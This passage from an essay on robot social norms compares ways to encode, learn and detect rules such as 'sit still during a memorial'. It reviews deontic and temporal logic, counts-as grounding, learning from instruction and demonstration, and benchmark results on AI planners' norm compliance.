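*Explicit Representation of Social Norms for Social Robots* (Carlucci, Nardi and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated one way to include such rules in a robot's plans, using a mobile robot at Sapienza University of Rome. The robot had to deliver printouts to a place behind a closed door, and since it had no arms, it needed people to load the paper and open the door. An ordinary planner first produced a plan without social norms. Eleven norms were listed separately, such as "if you have received help, say thank you" and "if it is crowded, stop". Mapping rules connected the norms to the plan, for example by specifying that the robot has received help once a person has loaded the paper. A program then inserted social actions before, after or alongside the practical ones, which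 increased the plan from 12 actions to 34.

Carlucci and colleagues tried the system in 70 runs on passers-by in the corridor, who had no warning. The robot completed the task in 42% of runs. In another 42% nobody answered its request, in 10% the person refused, and in 6% the person was willing but the task failed. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that these figures do not show whether the norms helped. The runs did show that they could change the robot's behaviour by switching norms on and off, without rewriting the task description.

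Every norm in their system requires an action, so an engineer would have to express a prohibition as a required action, such as "if there is a rite, hold". Holding needs a "conflict" line for each incompatible action. The line interrupts that action when the condition becomes true, and the robot restarts it when the condition becomes false. This suits the cup fairly well, because the robot would hold until the rite ended and then fetch it. But the engineer must think of every incompatible action. The conflict lines that Carlucci and colleagues list for stopping in a crowd cover driving to the printer and driving to the door, but not passing through the door.

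### A general rule and its exceptions

Suppose a fire breaks out in the kitchen during the rite, and the robot ought to go and alert someone asleep in the back bedroom. An engineer who had written a second rule for fires would now have two that apply:

- rite ⇒ F(move)
- fire ⇒ O(move)

Moving is both forbidden and obligatory. In standard deontic logic, two contradictory obligations make everything obligatory, including harmful actions. The engineer could add "and no fire" to the first rule. But the rule would also need clauses for the mother's permission and for a guest who faints, and the robot would have to rule out every exception before it could sit still.

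Defeasible deontic logic avoids this by letting one rule defeat another. A rule's conclusion stands unless a stronger rule with the opposite conclusion also applies. The engineer names the rules and states which is stronger:

- *r*₁: rite ⇒ F(move)
- *r*₂: fire ⇒ O(move)
- *r*₂ > *r*₁

In the third minute, only *r*₁ applies, so moving is forbidden. If the kitchen catches fire in the fourth minute, both rules apply and *r*₂ defeats *r*₁, so moving becomes obligatory without anyone having to edit *r*₁. The mother's permission can be a third rule, *r*₃, which also defeats *r*₁.

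Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, obtain similar behaviour from answer set programming, in which a solver searches for consistent sets of statements that satisfy the programmer's rules. Each norm becomes a "weak constraint", which a set of statements can break at a cost. The constraints have levels, and the solver minimises the cost at the highest level first. In one of their examples, a woman has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but her child needs to go to hospital. The promise is at level 2 and the child at level 3, and the solver returns a single answer, in which she takes the child to hospital. An engineer could put stillness at level 2 and the fire at level 3 in the same way. (How to decide the order is a harder question than how to write it down.)

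The language also has a "not" that means "there is no evidence that". The engineer can use it to write "during a rite, do not move, unless there is an exception". The robot can then sit still unless it has evidence of an exception such as a fire, without first proving that there isn't one. People treat exceptions the same way, but this makes the robot depend on a working smoke sensor.

The rules in this example specify what is forbidden at a given moment. To judge a whole plan, the robot must apply them repeatedly and keep track of when the rite starts and stops.

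### From the start of the rite to its end

Temporal logic deals with sequences of moments directly. The version that suits a ten-minute task is linear temporal logic over finite traces, where a *trace* is a list of what is true at each step from the first to the last. The sit-still rule becomes:

always ( start → ( not move, until end ) )

"Always" means that the part in brackets has to be true at every step of the trace. "*p* until *q*" means that *p* is true at each step from now until the first step at which *q* is true. Here are two robots on the same afternoon, in six steps:

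| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | | rite starts | cup appears | | rite ends | |
| Robot A | moves | holds | holds | holds | holds | moves |
| Robot B | moves | holds | holds | moves | holds | moves |

No rite starts at step 1, so the implication is true there and both robots may move. The rite starts at step 2 and ends at step 5, so the formula requires "not move" at steps 2, 3 and 4. Robot A stays still at all three, and no other step contains a start, so the formula is true of its trace. Robot B moves at step 4, so the formula is false of its trace.

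The engineer has to decide how the formula should treat a trace that stops before the rite ends, for example because the robot's battery dies in the eighth minute. The strict version of "until" requires the end of the rite to occur somewhere in the trace, so the formula is false even though the robot never moved. With the "weak" version, the formula is true if the robot held still for the whole trace. The weak version is the right one here, since the robot is not responsible for finishing the rite.

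The engineer can also choose which event counts as the end, such as a ten-minute timer running out or the family getting up from their chairs. The mother said ten minutes, but if the prayers run to twelve, she would presumably want the robot to wait.

A second formula can cover the errand: always (cup appears → eventually cup fetched). A planner that must satisfy both formulas can use Robot A's plan, provided that step 6 is the trip to the kitchen. The robot then postpones fetching the cup instead of abandoning the task. None of the earlier forms expresses this postponement as a requirement, although the interrupts of Carlucci and colleagues would produce it.

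The formula is less helpful once the robot has broken it. From step 4 onwards, it is false of Robot B's trace whatever the robot does next, so a second trip before the end does not change the verdict. The violation flag in the previous section is checked at each step, so it would record the second trip as well. To make the robot behave sensibly after a violation, an engineer must add something to the formula.

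### What counts as moving

All these rules contain the word "move", but a motor controller typically has no command with that name. It has commands for wheel speeds, neck angles and grip force. A rule against moving has no effect on them until something specifies which commands count as moving.

Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018), in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, take their answer from the philosopher John Searle, who analysed social facts with the formula "X counts as Y in context C". A certain piece of paper counts as money when people trade, and putting a paper in a box counts as voting in an election. For the robot, the counts-as rules might be:

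- Turning the wheels counts as moving during a rite.
- Turning the head counts as moving during a rite.
- Supplying current to the motors to keep the arm where it is does not count as moving.

The context matters because the same behaviour can count as different acts. A robot that turns its head towards a speaker at dinner is showing attention, but turning its head during silent prayer counts as fidgeting. In a trading example from Tomic and colleagues, the physical behaviour *give* counts as paying when the buyer gives cash and as delivering goods when the seller gives a battery. If the seller takes the cash and then gives the same cash back, the software does not count this as a trade, although both parties have given and taken something.

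Hatschka and colleagues have a simpler link of this kind, a rule that anyone who runs also moves:

Do(move) :- Do(run)

Their program discards any set of statements in which the robot does something forbidden. If moving is forbidden and a set has the robot running, the link from "run" to "move" adds "move" to the set, and the solver discards it. Nobody has to write a separate ban on running. But if nobody writes a link from "turn head" to "move", the ban doesn't stop the robot from turning its head.

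### One norm for different robots

Tomic and colleagues use counts-as rules to separate a norm from the machine that follows it. They put the norms into an *institution*, which has four parts:

*I* = ⟨Arts, Roles, Acts, Norms⟩

"Arts" is short for artifacts, the objects that matter to the activity. Football has artifacts such as the ball and the goals, roles such as goalkeeper and referee, acts such as attacking and defending, and norms that connect them. The institution doesn't refer to any particular body, so it applies to children in a meadow as well as robots in a laboratory.

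A separate description, the *domain*, lists the actual agents, objects and behaviours, along with which agent can do what. A *grounding* links the two by assigning agents to roles, behaviours to acts and objects to artifacts, so two trees can be the goalposts and Tom the goalkeeper.

For the memorial, an engineer could create an institution with the roles Mourner and Attendant, and the norm mustNot(Attendant, Move, Room). The norm stays the same for every machine in the house, while the grounding differs:

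| Machine | Behaviours that count as *Move* |
|---|---|
| Home robot | drive, turn head, raise arm |
| Vacuum cleaner | drive, spin brushes |
| Speaker with a swivelling screen | swivel |

When the family buys a new robot, somebody has to write a new row, but nobody has to explain memorials again.

To give a norm a precise meaning, Tomic and colleagues equate it with a set of *trajectories*, which are complete histories of the domain over an interval of time. Their "must" norm, for instance, is the set of trajectories in which each agent in the role performs a suitable behaviour at least once. They mention "must not" as a possible norm, with the example that a referee must not play, but do not work out its definition. The natural one is:

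mustNot(role, act, artifact) = all trajectories in which, for every agent *a* in the role, every behaviour *b* that counts as the act, and every time *t* in the interval, active(*b*, *a*) is false at *t*

A push from the toddler would not break this norm, because none of the robot's behaviours would be active.

Under this definition, an incomplete grounding also breaks a prohibition more easily than an obligation. Before the robots start, the software checks that the grounding is "admissible", which includes checking that each agent with an obligation has at least one behaviour that would fulfil it. That is enough for an obligation, but a prohibition works only if the grounding lists every behaviour that would violate it, and the software does not check this. If the engineer leaves "turn head" out of the home robot's row, every check will pass and the robot will turn its head during the prayers.

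An engineer can avoid this by reversing the default, so that during a rite everything is forbidden except what a short list permits. *A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025) implements norm-guided planning with both defaults, calling them permissive and prohibitive closure. Prohibitive closure is closer to what the mother meant by "sit still". The short list would have to include holding posture, listening, and responding to a fire. If the engineer forgot the last item, the robot might ignore the smoke alarm, whereas a gap in a list of bans might let it fidget.

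Tomic and colleagues tested the framework in 2018 with a children's game in a laboratory at Örebro University in Sweden. A runner had to visit letters marked on the floor and say a word beginning with each one, while a catcher chased the runner. In the first version, both players were robots. The catcher could follow a radio tag reader but could not drive to a chosen spot, so the grounding linked "catch" to following the reader. When a child took over as the runner, the researchers changed the assignment of agents to roles but kept the game's norms.

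The demonstration supports the claim that one set of norms can serve different players. It is weaker evidence about forbidding actions, because the game's norms specified what the players had to do, where and with which letter, and how many players there could be. The framework also allows an agent only one role at a time, and Tomic and colleagues left overlapping institutions, such as a game played at a school with its own rules, to later work. The framework would need to be extended to such cases for a home robot that attends a memorial while responsible for reminding the grandfather to take his tablets.

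### The mother's own words

If the task planner is a language model, the engineer can skip the notation and put the mother's sentence into the model's instructions: "Sit still for ten minutes while we hold the memorial." The model then chooses each step from a list of the robot's skills, such as *go to*, *pick up*, *speak* and *wait*. It should choose *wait* each time, but this isn't guaranteed.

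This form can express more than any of the others. The mother can add "but if Grandpa asks for his tablets, bring them", and nobody has to define a predicate for it. The model also fills in much that she leaves out. Its training on text about fires and funerals lets it treat a burning kitchen as an exception, and it can interpret "sitting still" without a definition.

That judgement is also the drawback, because the engineer cannot inspect it in advance. Software can check a finished plan against a temporal formula step by step and get the same result every time, but when the rule is a sentence, the engineer has to test the model in many situations. The model might treat handing a tissue to a weeping guest as a kindness that the mother would surely allow. She might agree, or she might have wanted the robot to stay away for ten minutes.

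Olson's thesis offers a compromise, in which people state norms in English and software translates them into explicit rules. From "You should not eat in the library", the parser takes the status from "should not", the behaviour from "eat" and the context from "in the library". Olson tested it on 105 sentences. A person could read the resulting rule and correct it before the robot used it. The mother's sentence would be harder to translate, because "sit still" is a positive command that rules out nearly everything else, and the parser would have to connect the duration "for ten minutes" to the start of the rite.

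### Which layer holds the rule

The form of a rule partly determines where in the controller it can go. A no-go zone suits the motion planner, which already works with maps. Rules about rites and permissions suit the task planner, which has terms for them. A timer or a temporal formula can also go into a *supervisor*, a program that monitors the commands on their way to the motors. An engineer can convert the sit-still formula into a state machine with three states, "no rite", "rite under way" and "rule broken".

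Ribino and Lodato, of Italy's National Research Council, use a three-layer design. The top layer represents goals, norms and other people's expectations, the middle layer decides what to do, and the bottom layer runs the chosen tasks. In their example, a robot on its way to collect a parcel bumps into someone, and the middle layer adds an apology to the plan. The design works well for adding an action, but forbidding one is harder because the norms cannot affect what the bottom layer does on its own.

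*Too Cool for School*, a 2014 paper by Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, describes a hospital robot that fetches a boy called Tom for lessons. If Tom's roommate is asleep, the planner sets the social context to "Silent" and replaces the spoken request with a beep and a message on the screen. The planner made this switch correctly in a trial with a real robot, with the experimenter typing in the sensor readings. But the condition applied only to how the robot delivered its message, not to driving into the bedroom, so the planner would send the robot in past the sleeping child however loud its wheels were.

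A rule that exists only in the motion planner has different gaps. The planner can block paths to the cup, but it may have no control over the head or the loudspeaker. The rule also depends on the robot's map being accurate. Samsung warns that a Jet Bot may clean a no-go zone if it does not start from its station or if somebody has moved the station.

A supervisor covers more actions, because it can block the head reflex and the trip to the charger as well as planned errands. But a supervisor alone doesn't give the task planner the rule. When the robot detects a cup, the planner still sends it to fetch the cup and receives an error. The planner may try again, or treat the error as a mechanical fault and have the robot ask the nearest person for help, which interrupts the rite even though the robot has stayed in place. The supervisor also needs a signal from the perception software when the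 rite starts and ends.

Some commands come from outside the robot's planner. 1X sometimes has human operators control its home robot, NEO, remotely. Ynetnews' *NEO* reports that owners will be able to set the hours when operators may take over and mark rooms the robot may not enter under remote control. If the sit-still rule were only in NEO's task planner, it would not stop an operator from driving the robot across the living room.

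So the rule probably needs to be in several layers, and the copies have to agree. If the supervisor's timer runs out at ten minutes while the task planner is still waiting for the family to stand up, the robot may drive to its charger during the last prayer. The approach of Tomic and colleagues could help here, although they designed it for different robots rather than the layers of one robot. The controller would store the norm and its start and end once, and each layer would have its own list of what counts as moving. The task planner would count any errand that involves leaving the spot, the motion planner would count any path longer than zero, and the supervisor would count any wheel or joint speed above a small tolerance.

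## Learning the rules and noticing when they apply

The memorial rule was easy to write down because the mother had said what she wanted. Most families have many more rules than they would dictate to a machine, so a home robot has to learn some of them from what people say, do and object to. It also has to notice when a rule applies, because a condition such as rite(living room) has no effect unless the robot can detect that a rite has begun.

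### Instruction and correction

Telling a robot a rule is the quickest way to teach it, but people contradict each other. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2021) describes a system that combines what different speakers tell it. For each behaviour in each context, the system stores how common the behaviour is separately from whether it is obligatory, optional or forbidden. It treats "People often cry at funerals" as evidence about how common crying is, so it does not conclude that mourners must cry.

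Each instruction puts 0.9 of its weight on the status the speaker named and leaves 0.1 unassigned, since no speaker is fully reliable. The system then merges the instructions with a rule from Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for combining uncertain evidence. Suppose the mother says that the robot must not move during a rite, and the aunt agrees. The unassigned weight shrinks to 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and "forbidden" now has 0.99. Then an uncle says that the robot may move if it likes:

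- forbidden: 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099
- optional: 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009
- unassigned: 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

The system discards the remaining 0.891, which belongs to combinations that contradict each other. Dividing by the 0.109 that is left gives 0.91 for "forbidden", 0.08 for "optional" and 0.01 unassigned, so the robot would still believe the rule. But the system gives every speaker the same weight, so two guests who disagreed with the mother could outweigh her, even in her own house.

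Olson and Forbus tested the system on 100 sentences that introduced a norm and 135 that did not. It found a norm in all 100 and wrongly found a norm in 4 of the other 135. It then correctly answered all 94 questions about what it had learned. The researchers had written or simplified the sentences, which were short, so the test shows that the system can keep track of norms when the input is clean. Conversation in which people talk over one another, as a family might at dinner, would be much harder.

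A correction usually contains less information than an instruction. Suppose the robot has been told nothing and sets off for the cup, and the aunt says "Not now!" The robot learns only that one action was wrong on one occasion. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2019) presents a way to generalise from such corrections. The software starts with the broadest rule, "never do this", and adds conditions until the rule still covers the forbidden case but as few as possible of the cases people have allowed.

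If the robot has fetched cups on many evenings without complaint, "never fetch cups" is too broad, so the rule needs a condition that sets this evening apart. "Candles are lit" would work, but so would "six people are present" or "it is Sunday", and the robot cannot tell from a single correction which is right. The aunt could help by giving a reason. In one of Tan and colleagues' examples, somebody stops a cleaning robot from picking up a mug by saying "Don't, that's Casey's!" The robot can learn from this that the mug belongs to Casey, that it must leave the mug alone, and that Casey's ownership is the reason.

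Designers can also collect corrections before the robot moves in. In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) propose a game in which the software describes what it would do in a given setting and people tell it whether that would be acceptable. This may be especially useful for prohibitions, because people are not very good at listing them. The aunt would probably never think to list "do not collect cups", but she would object if the software proposed it. In one study, 80 people saw pictures of settings such as a library and a beach, and had a minute per picture to type either what one is supposed to do there or what one is not allowed to do. They produced on average 1.5 fewer prohibitions than prescriptions. In a second study, 100 people were also slower and less reliable at recognising a scene's prohibitions than its prescriptions.

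The same research suggests that prohibitions carry over between settings better than prescriptions do. Of the prohibitions people named most often, 46% appeared in only one of the eight scenes, compared with 87.5% of the prescriptions. A robot that has learned not to make noise in a library therefore already knows one of the rules for a memorial, although it would still have to learn about the cups.

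### Learning by watching

A robot can also watch people who already know the rules. Scheutz and Little (2025), in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, have the robot extract the norms from demonstrations first and learn its task afterwards:

1. When a demonstrator takes an action in some state, the robot records that action as obligatory in that state.
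2. If another demonstration has a different action in the same state, the robot changes both actions to permitted.
3. The robot treats every action that nobody has demonstrated in that state as forbidden.
4. The robot then learns the task by trial and reward, choosing only among the actions that are left. Where a state has a single obligatory action, it has nothing to learn.

If every relative stays seated once the candles are lit, "hold" becomes obligatory in that state. If one uncle then gets up to open a window, holding and going to the window are both permitted, and neither is obligatory. A single exception is enough to remove the obligation because the method assumes that all the demonstrators follow the norms.

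Scheutz and Little tested the method in a simulated supermarket, where software monitors checked for twelve kinds of violation, including shoplifting, bumping into people and standing too close to them. In the first task, a shopper had to find the baskets from anywhere in the store. After 1,000 demonstrations, the learner had an obligatory action for 278 (80%) of the 349 locations where it had to choose one. It could complete the task nearly every time from the start of training. An ordinary reinforcement learner, which lost 50 points per violation, needed around 1,500 training episodes to do well. On a full shopping trip, an ordinary learner could commit more than 50 violations per episode early in training.

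The norm learner committed no norm violations because its design limited it to actions that a norm-abiding demonstrator had already chosen, and every action in this simulation had a predictable result.

The 278 obligations are harder to accept as real norms. The demonstrations came from a trained software agent that lost a point for every step, so it took short routes, and the learner recorded those routes as obligations. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an "obligatory" action may only be the best one in that state, and a "forbidden" one only inefficient. That does little harm if the robot only has to fetch a basket. But a robot that explained its behaviour to the family, or had to decide which rule to break in an emergency, would treat its own habits as the family's norms.

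The learned rules are also tied to exact states. If a toddler pushes the robot into a spot that no demonstration covered, every action there counts as forbidden, and the robot has no guidance on how to get out. A memorial with seven chairs instead of six might also count as an entirely new state.

A second algorithm looks for more general rules. It finds locations that several demonstrations share, checks which facts changed between one shared location and the next, and proposes each change as an obligation. From two shopping trips, it derived the rule that a shopper must get a basket, put something in it, pay and leave. This summarizes shopping sensibly, but the algorithm would do badly at a memorial because it proposes an obligation only when something changes, and nothing changes while everybody sits still. It might learn that people must sit down at the beginning and stand up at the end,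 but miss the rule that applies during the ten minutes in between.

### Learning a rule and then an exception

*Symplex* (Deane and Ray, 2025) learns prohibitions by looking for rewarding actions that people don't take. It alternates between two programs. The first, a reinforcement learner, works out the most rewarding way to reach a goal and picks out an action it would take but the expert demonstrators never took, as a candidate for a prohibition. The second turns the candidate into a readable rule using inductive logic programming, which searches for general rules that fit a set of examples. The system then adds a penalty for everything the rule covers, and the cycle repeats.

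In a simulated town, the reinforcement learner might find that driving across open ground is the shortest way to its destination. No expert does this, so the system infers a rule against leaving the road. It also learns not to enter a junction on a red light. Because the rules are written in terms of roads and lights instead of map coordinates, they can apply in another town.

Deane and Ray then gave the system demonstrations from a larger map, where drivers had to leave the road to avoid a pothole. If "stay on the road" were absolute, the car would be stuck. In Symplex, newer rules have larger penalties than older ones, so the car goes around the pothole by leaving the road, which has the smaller penalty. A person can also step in while the system is forming a rule, for instance by rejecting it or supplying an example that reveals an exception.

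The three-page paper demonstrates these behaviours but gives no success rates, so it is hard to say how reliable the method is. The order of lessons also matters because the penalties are graded. A robot that learned about memorials first and kitchen fires second would correctly rank the fire higher. Somebody would have to check the ranking, because if the robot learned these in the opposite order, the newer rule about stillness would have the larger penalty and the robot might stay in place during a fire.

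Still, looking for missed opportunities works well in the cup example. If the robot would collect an empty cup but six people leave it where it is, there may be a rule against collecting it. This inference depends on the people sharing the robot's goal, though, and perhaps none of them cares about the cup.

### Why is everyone sitting still?

Bicchieri's definition implies that a robot cannot identify a norm from stillness alone. Six people who sit still for several minutes may be obeying a norm, avoiding a hazard such as broken glass on the floor, or resting after lunch. The robot would see much the same thing if it watched for another hour.

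The difference matters once circumstances change. If the reason is glass on the floor, a robot with hard wheels may be free to cross the room, and everyone can move once somebody sweeps it up. If people are resting, the robot can take the cup, and they may appreciate it. Only the norm requires the robot to stay where it is even when the floor is clean.

Olson and Forbus describe a similar case, in which a child at a restaurant sees another child throw peanut shells on the floor and nobody objects. Throwing shells is evidently not forbidden there, but it could be obligatory or optional. Their theory can assign the evidence to the pair "obligatory or optional" without dividing it between the two. A robot watching the seated relatives should treat its evidence the same way, whereas Scheutz and Little's learner would immediately record sitting as obligatory.

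To tell the explanations apart, the robot needs observations that are more likely under some explanations than others. In this illustration, which uses made-up but reasonable probabilities, the robot starts by giving each explanation a probability of one third. After each observation, it multiplies each explanation's current probability by how likely the observation would be if that explanation were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

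| Observation | Likelihood under norm / hazard / rest | Probability of norm / hazard / rest afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves for several minutes | 0.9 / 0.9 / 0.6 | 0.38 / 0.38 / 0.25 |
| A phone rings in the hall and nobody gets up | 0.8 / 0.8 / 0.1 | 0.48 / 0.48 / 0.04 |
| A child gets up, and the adults frown but do not rush to stop her | 0.7 / 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.87 / 0.12 / 0.01 |

The phone gives people a reason to move, so if they stay still they are probably not just resting, but either the norm or the glass could be keeping them in place. The adults' reaction to the child distinguishes between the two, because people who feared for her feet would pick her up or shout a warning. A whispered apology from somebody who has to leave, or everyone falling silent at the same moment, would also suggest a norm. The robot could also watch whether people start moving once somebody has swept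 the floor.

Most of these signs appear only when somebody breaks the rule or is tempted to, so a robot in a well-behaved family may wait a long time for one. It could test the rule by moving and watching for frowns, but it could then break the rule itself, like the child in the example. It can avoid this by asking the mother the day before.

### Actions that nobody mentioned

A learner must choose a default for actions that nobody has mentioned or demonstrated, just as an engineer must when writing the rules by hand. Philosophers call the permissive default (whatever is not forbidden is permitted) the *natural liberty principle* and the prohibitive one the *residual prohibition principle*. Tan and colleagues' robot follows natural liberty, and Scheutz and Little's learner follows residual prohibition.

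Whether people treat an unmentioned action as allowed or forbidden seems to depend on how they learn the rules. Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, told 80 adults about a farm with four barns, where the mice have a book containing only two rules. Participants who read that mice are allowed to visit the red barn and the yellow barn then rated whether a mouse may visit the green barn, giving an average of 1.93 on a scale from 1 (not permissible) to 6 (permissible). The average was 5.74 among those who read that mice must not visit the red or yellow barn. This is reasonable if the teacher knows the rules and is trying to be informative, since a teacher who lists the permitted barns presumably means that the others are off limits.

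Obligations make it less clear what else is allowed. Another 40 adults read that mice *must* visit the red and yellow barns. Their average rating for whether the green barn was permissible was 4.02, not reliably above the midpoint of 3.5, although they tended to deny that it was forbidden. Stegall and colleagues also tested children aged four to six, who drew the opposite conclusion from the adults. "Sit still" is also an obligation. It clearly rules out driving to the kitchen, but it leaves open whether the robot may change the picture on its display or answer a whispered question, and family members may make different assumptions.

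People also cannot demonstrate everything a robot does, such as driving to a charging station and plugging itself in. Under residual prohibition, a robot that learned only by watching people would never charge its battery.

The default should therefore depend on the context. Residual prohibition suits a rite, because most actions can wait ten minutes. On an ordinary afternoon it would make the robot useless, so natural liberty is the better choice. But the robot can switch defaults only if it notices that the rite has begun.

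### Failing to notice

Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *NormAct*, tested whether AI models follow norms that nobody has mentioned. They built 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of eleven everyday tasks. In each scene, a model controls a character and receives a first-person picture, a copy of the picture with the objects numbered, and an ordinary goal that it can reach with or without breaking a norm. For example, a friend asks for help finding his ball, which is in somebody else's bedroom with the door open. The character can go in and take the ball or tell the friend where it is.

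The model chooses from a fixed list of actions, including waiting, and has at most three rounds of planning and acting. Software then scores the sequence of actions separately for reaching the goal and for following the norm. A violation along the way counts even if the final state is fine, so the intrusion would still count if the ball were returned to its place afterwards.

GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro served as planners. Each attempted every scene under three conditions, for a total of 1,650 trials per condition. When the instructions contained only the goal, the planners reached it in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. In 779 trials, nearly half, they reached the goal but broke the norm. A broad reminder, such as "Please follow traffic rules", raised compliance to 43.9%, and stating the specific rule raised it to 63.8%. The planners both reached the goal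 and followed the norm in 20.3% of trials with the goal alone, 34.5% with the broad reminder and 50.6% with the specific rule.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. Without a reminder, planners stayed out of the bedroom and left the ball alone in 0.7% of trials, but they did so in 71.3% once they had the rule. They never put a borrowed mop back or washed a used dish without a reminder. In the queueing task, however, compliance was slightly lower with the exact rule (32.0%) than with the broad reminder (35.3%).

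Planners could also comply by giving up on their goal. In one task, the character is lost and has to ask for directions without interrupting people who are talking. When the rule was stated, planners complied in 92.7% of trials, but they both complied and asked someone in only 42.7%. In half of the trials, they avoided interrupting anyone by not asking. At the memorial, this would be a harmless mistake, because the mother wants the robot to do nothing.

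The memorial also differs from these tasks because the robot has no polite way to fetch the cup immediately. It has to wait ten minutes, and no NormAct scene lasts that long. The results are good evidence that planners often overlook unstated norms, but they provide little evidence about whether a planner that noticed a rite would wait until it ended.

### What the planners were missing

A planner may take the ball from the bedroom because it has not learned the norm, or because it fails to connect the norm with the open door. To find out which, Zhao and colleagues kept Gemini 3 Pro as the planner and varied the extra information it received. The figures are percentages of the 550 scenes.

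| Extra information | Goal reached | Norm followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6 | 21.6 | 19.5 |
| Broad reminder | 78.9 | 43.5 | 43.5 |
| The specific rule | 74.9 | 70.4 | 59.6 |
| Five general norms from a database | 83.6 | 24.5 | 23.1 |
| Description of the relevant scene | 67.5 | 67.1 | 50.2 |
| Hint from a small trained model | 74.2 | 50.2 | 46.0 |

The database norms barely helped, although there are more than 150,000 of them. Describing the relevant facts, such as that people are standing in line near the pickup point, helped almost as much as stating the rule. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is picking out what matters in the scene. The planner seems to have learned the rule against jumping queues, since it usually follows the rule once somebody points out the queue.

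Broad reminders such as "Please follow traffic rules" doubled compliance, even though they contain no facts about the scene. Part of the problem therefore seems to be that the planner does not check for norms at all when it has an ordinary goal.

The table may also exaggerate the gap between scene descriptions and general norms. People wrote the descriptions knowing which norm each scene was testing. The bedroom description adds that the character needs to "consider whether you should enter although the bedroom door is open", which is close to stating the rule. Also, nobody checked whether the five norms from the database were relevant to the scene. If the search usually returned irrelevant ones, the low score reflects the search more than the value of knowing the norms.

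The hints in the last row came from NormPredictor, a small vision-language model that Zhao and colleagues trained on 1,100 synthetic pictures to describe a scene and name the norm that applies. It named the right norm in 67.3% of scenes. When it was given only the goal, compliance dropped from 50.2% to 36.7%, so the picture was useful. But its training pictures covered the same eleven tasks as the test, and a memorial is not one of them. A correct hint was also sometimes not enough, since NormPredictor named the right norm in 94% of the bedroom scenes but Gemini reached the goal without breaking the norm in only 16% of them.

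An AI model also sorted the failures by cause. Without reminders, the planners failed to infer the norm in 47.3% of all trials, compared with 12.5% when they had the rule. Failures to reconcile the norm with the goal rose from 6.8% to 21.9%. These figures are rough, because a human reviewer who could see the model's labels agreed with 81% of them.

EGONORMIA, the video test by Rezaei and colleagues, had broadly similar results. It has 1,853 multiple-choice questions about first-person video clips. A model has to choose the most appropriate next action from five options and then the best justification. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both right 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for humans. The researchers examined the models' reasoning on 100 questions and attributed more than 70% of the errors to faulty reasoning about norms and less than 25% to misperceiving the scene.

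This is compatible with the emphasis on visual evidence in *NormAct*, because in both tests the models can usually detect the people and objects but have trouble working out what these mean for their own behaviour. Models in EGONORMIA are also asked outright for the appropriate action, which in effect reminds them to consider it. They still did much worse than people, which suggests that reminding a robot to be polite would solve only part of the problem.

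Retrieval helped in EGONORMIA, however. When GPT-4o received the five most similar examples from the dataset, its score rose from 39.8% to 49.2%, while random examples raised it only to 41.3%. On eleven questions about videos of robots, its correct answers rose from one to five. Retrieval probably helped here because the examples showed what to do in particular situations, whereas the database in *NormAct* supplied general rules. A home robot might likewise learn more from a record of last year's memorial than from general rules of etiquette.

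Neither test closely matches conditions in a real home. *NormAct* uses synthetic scenes without sensor noise or motor control, and ran each scene only once per condition. EGONORMIA uses real footage but removes the sound, so audio cues such as a prayer were unavailable to the models. All of its annotators were from the United States. The models it tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the 53.7% score is no longer a good estimate of what the best models can do. The *NormAct* figures are more recent, but newer planners may do better on that test too.

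### Acting on an uncertain guess

Even a good recognition system will sometimes give uncertain results, for example when the robot has no instruction from the mother and sees six people sitting quietly with candles lit. Tan and colleagues handle a similar problem by having the user set a threshold. If the robot estimates a 75% chance that a wallet belongs to someone, it will refuse to throw the wallet away as long as the threshold is below 75%.

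The threshold can be calculated from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose that moving during a rite costs 9 points and sitting still needlessly costs 1. If *p* is the probability that a rite is under way, then:

- expected cost of moving: 9*p*
- expected cost of holding: 1 × (1 − *p*)

Sitting still has the lower expected loss when 9*p* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* > 1/(9 + 1) = 0.1. The robot should therefore sit still whenever the chance of a rite is more than 10%, even if there is probably no rite.

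A low threshold matters because rites are rare. Suppose that the family holds one on 1 evening in 200, and that candles and quiet company occur at 80% of rites but only 2% of other evenings. When the robot sees them, the probability of a rite is:

*p* = (0.005 × 0.8) / (0.005 × 0.8 + 0.995 × 0.02) ≈ 0.17

The robot should therefore leave the cups on the table, although this will be the wrong choice about five times out of six. The family would have to tolerate a few evenings when the cups stayed there for no reason.

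The penalties apply to mistakes about whether a rite is under way. The robot loses 9 points if it moves because it wrongly concludes that there is no rite, and 1 point if it holds still when there is none. If it is certain that a rite is under way, then *p* = 1, so the expected penalty is 0 for holding and 9 for moving, and the cup does not enter the calculation. The robot therefore does not weigh a rule it knows to be in force against clean cups, which is the approach that Raz's argument called into question.

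That protection weakens if the designers let the penalty for needless stillness grow. With six cups on the table, they might set it at 6 points, which would raise the threshold to 6/(9 + 6) = 0.4. With a thousand cups and a penalty of 1,000 points, the threshold would be above 0.99. No recognition system is completely certain, so with enough cups to collect, the robot could always justify moving, however small its doubt. One remedy is to fix the threshold in advance, whatever the errand, and have the robot treat the rite as certain whenever *p* is above it.

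The calculation also depends on accurate probabilities. If the software reports 5% in situations where a rite is under way 20% of the time, the robot will move when it should hold, and the formula will not reveal the mistake. *NormAct* is worrying here because a planner that does not account for norms produces no probability of a rite, not even a low one.

When the robot's estimate is near the threshold, however, it should usually wait and gather more evidence. Waiting another thirty seconds does little harm, and somebody may start to pray or turn on the television in the meantime. If the robot crosses the room during a rite, it cannot undo the interruption.

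### Knowing when it is over

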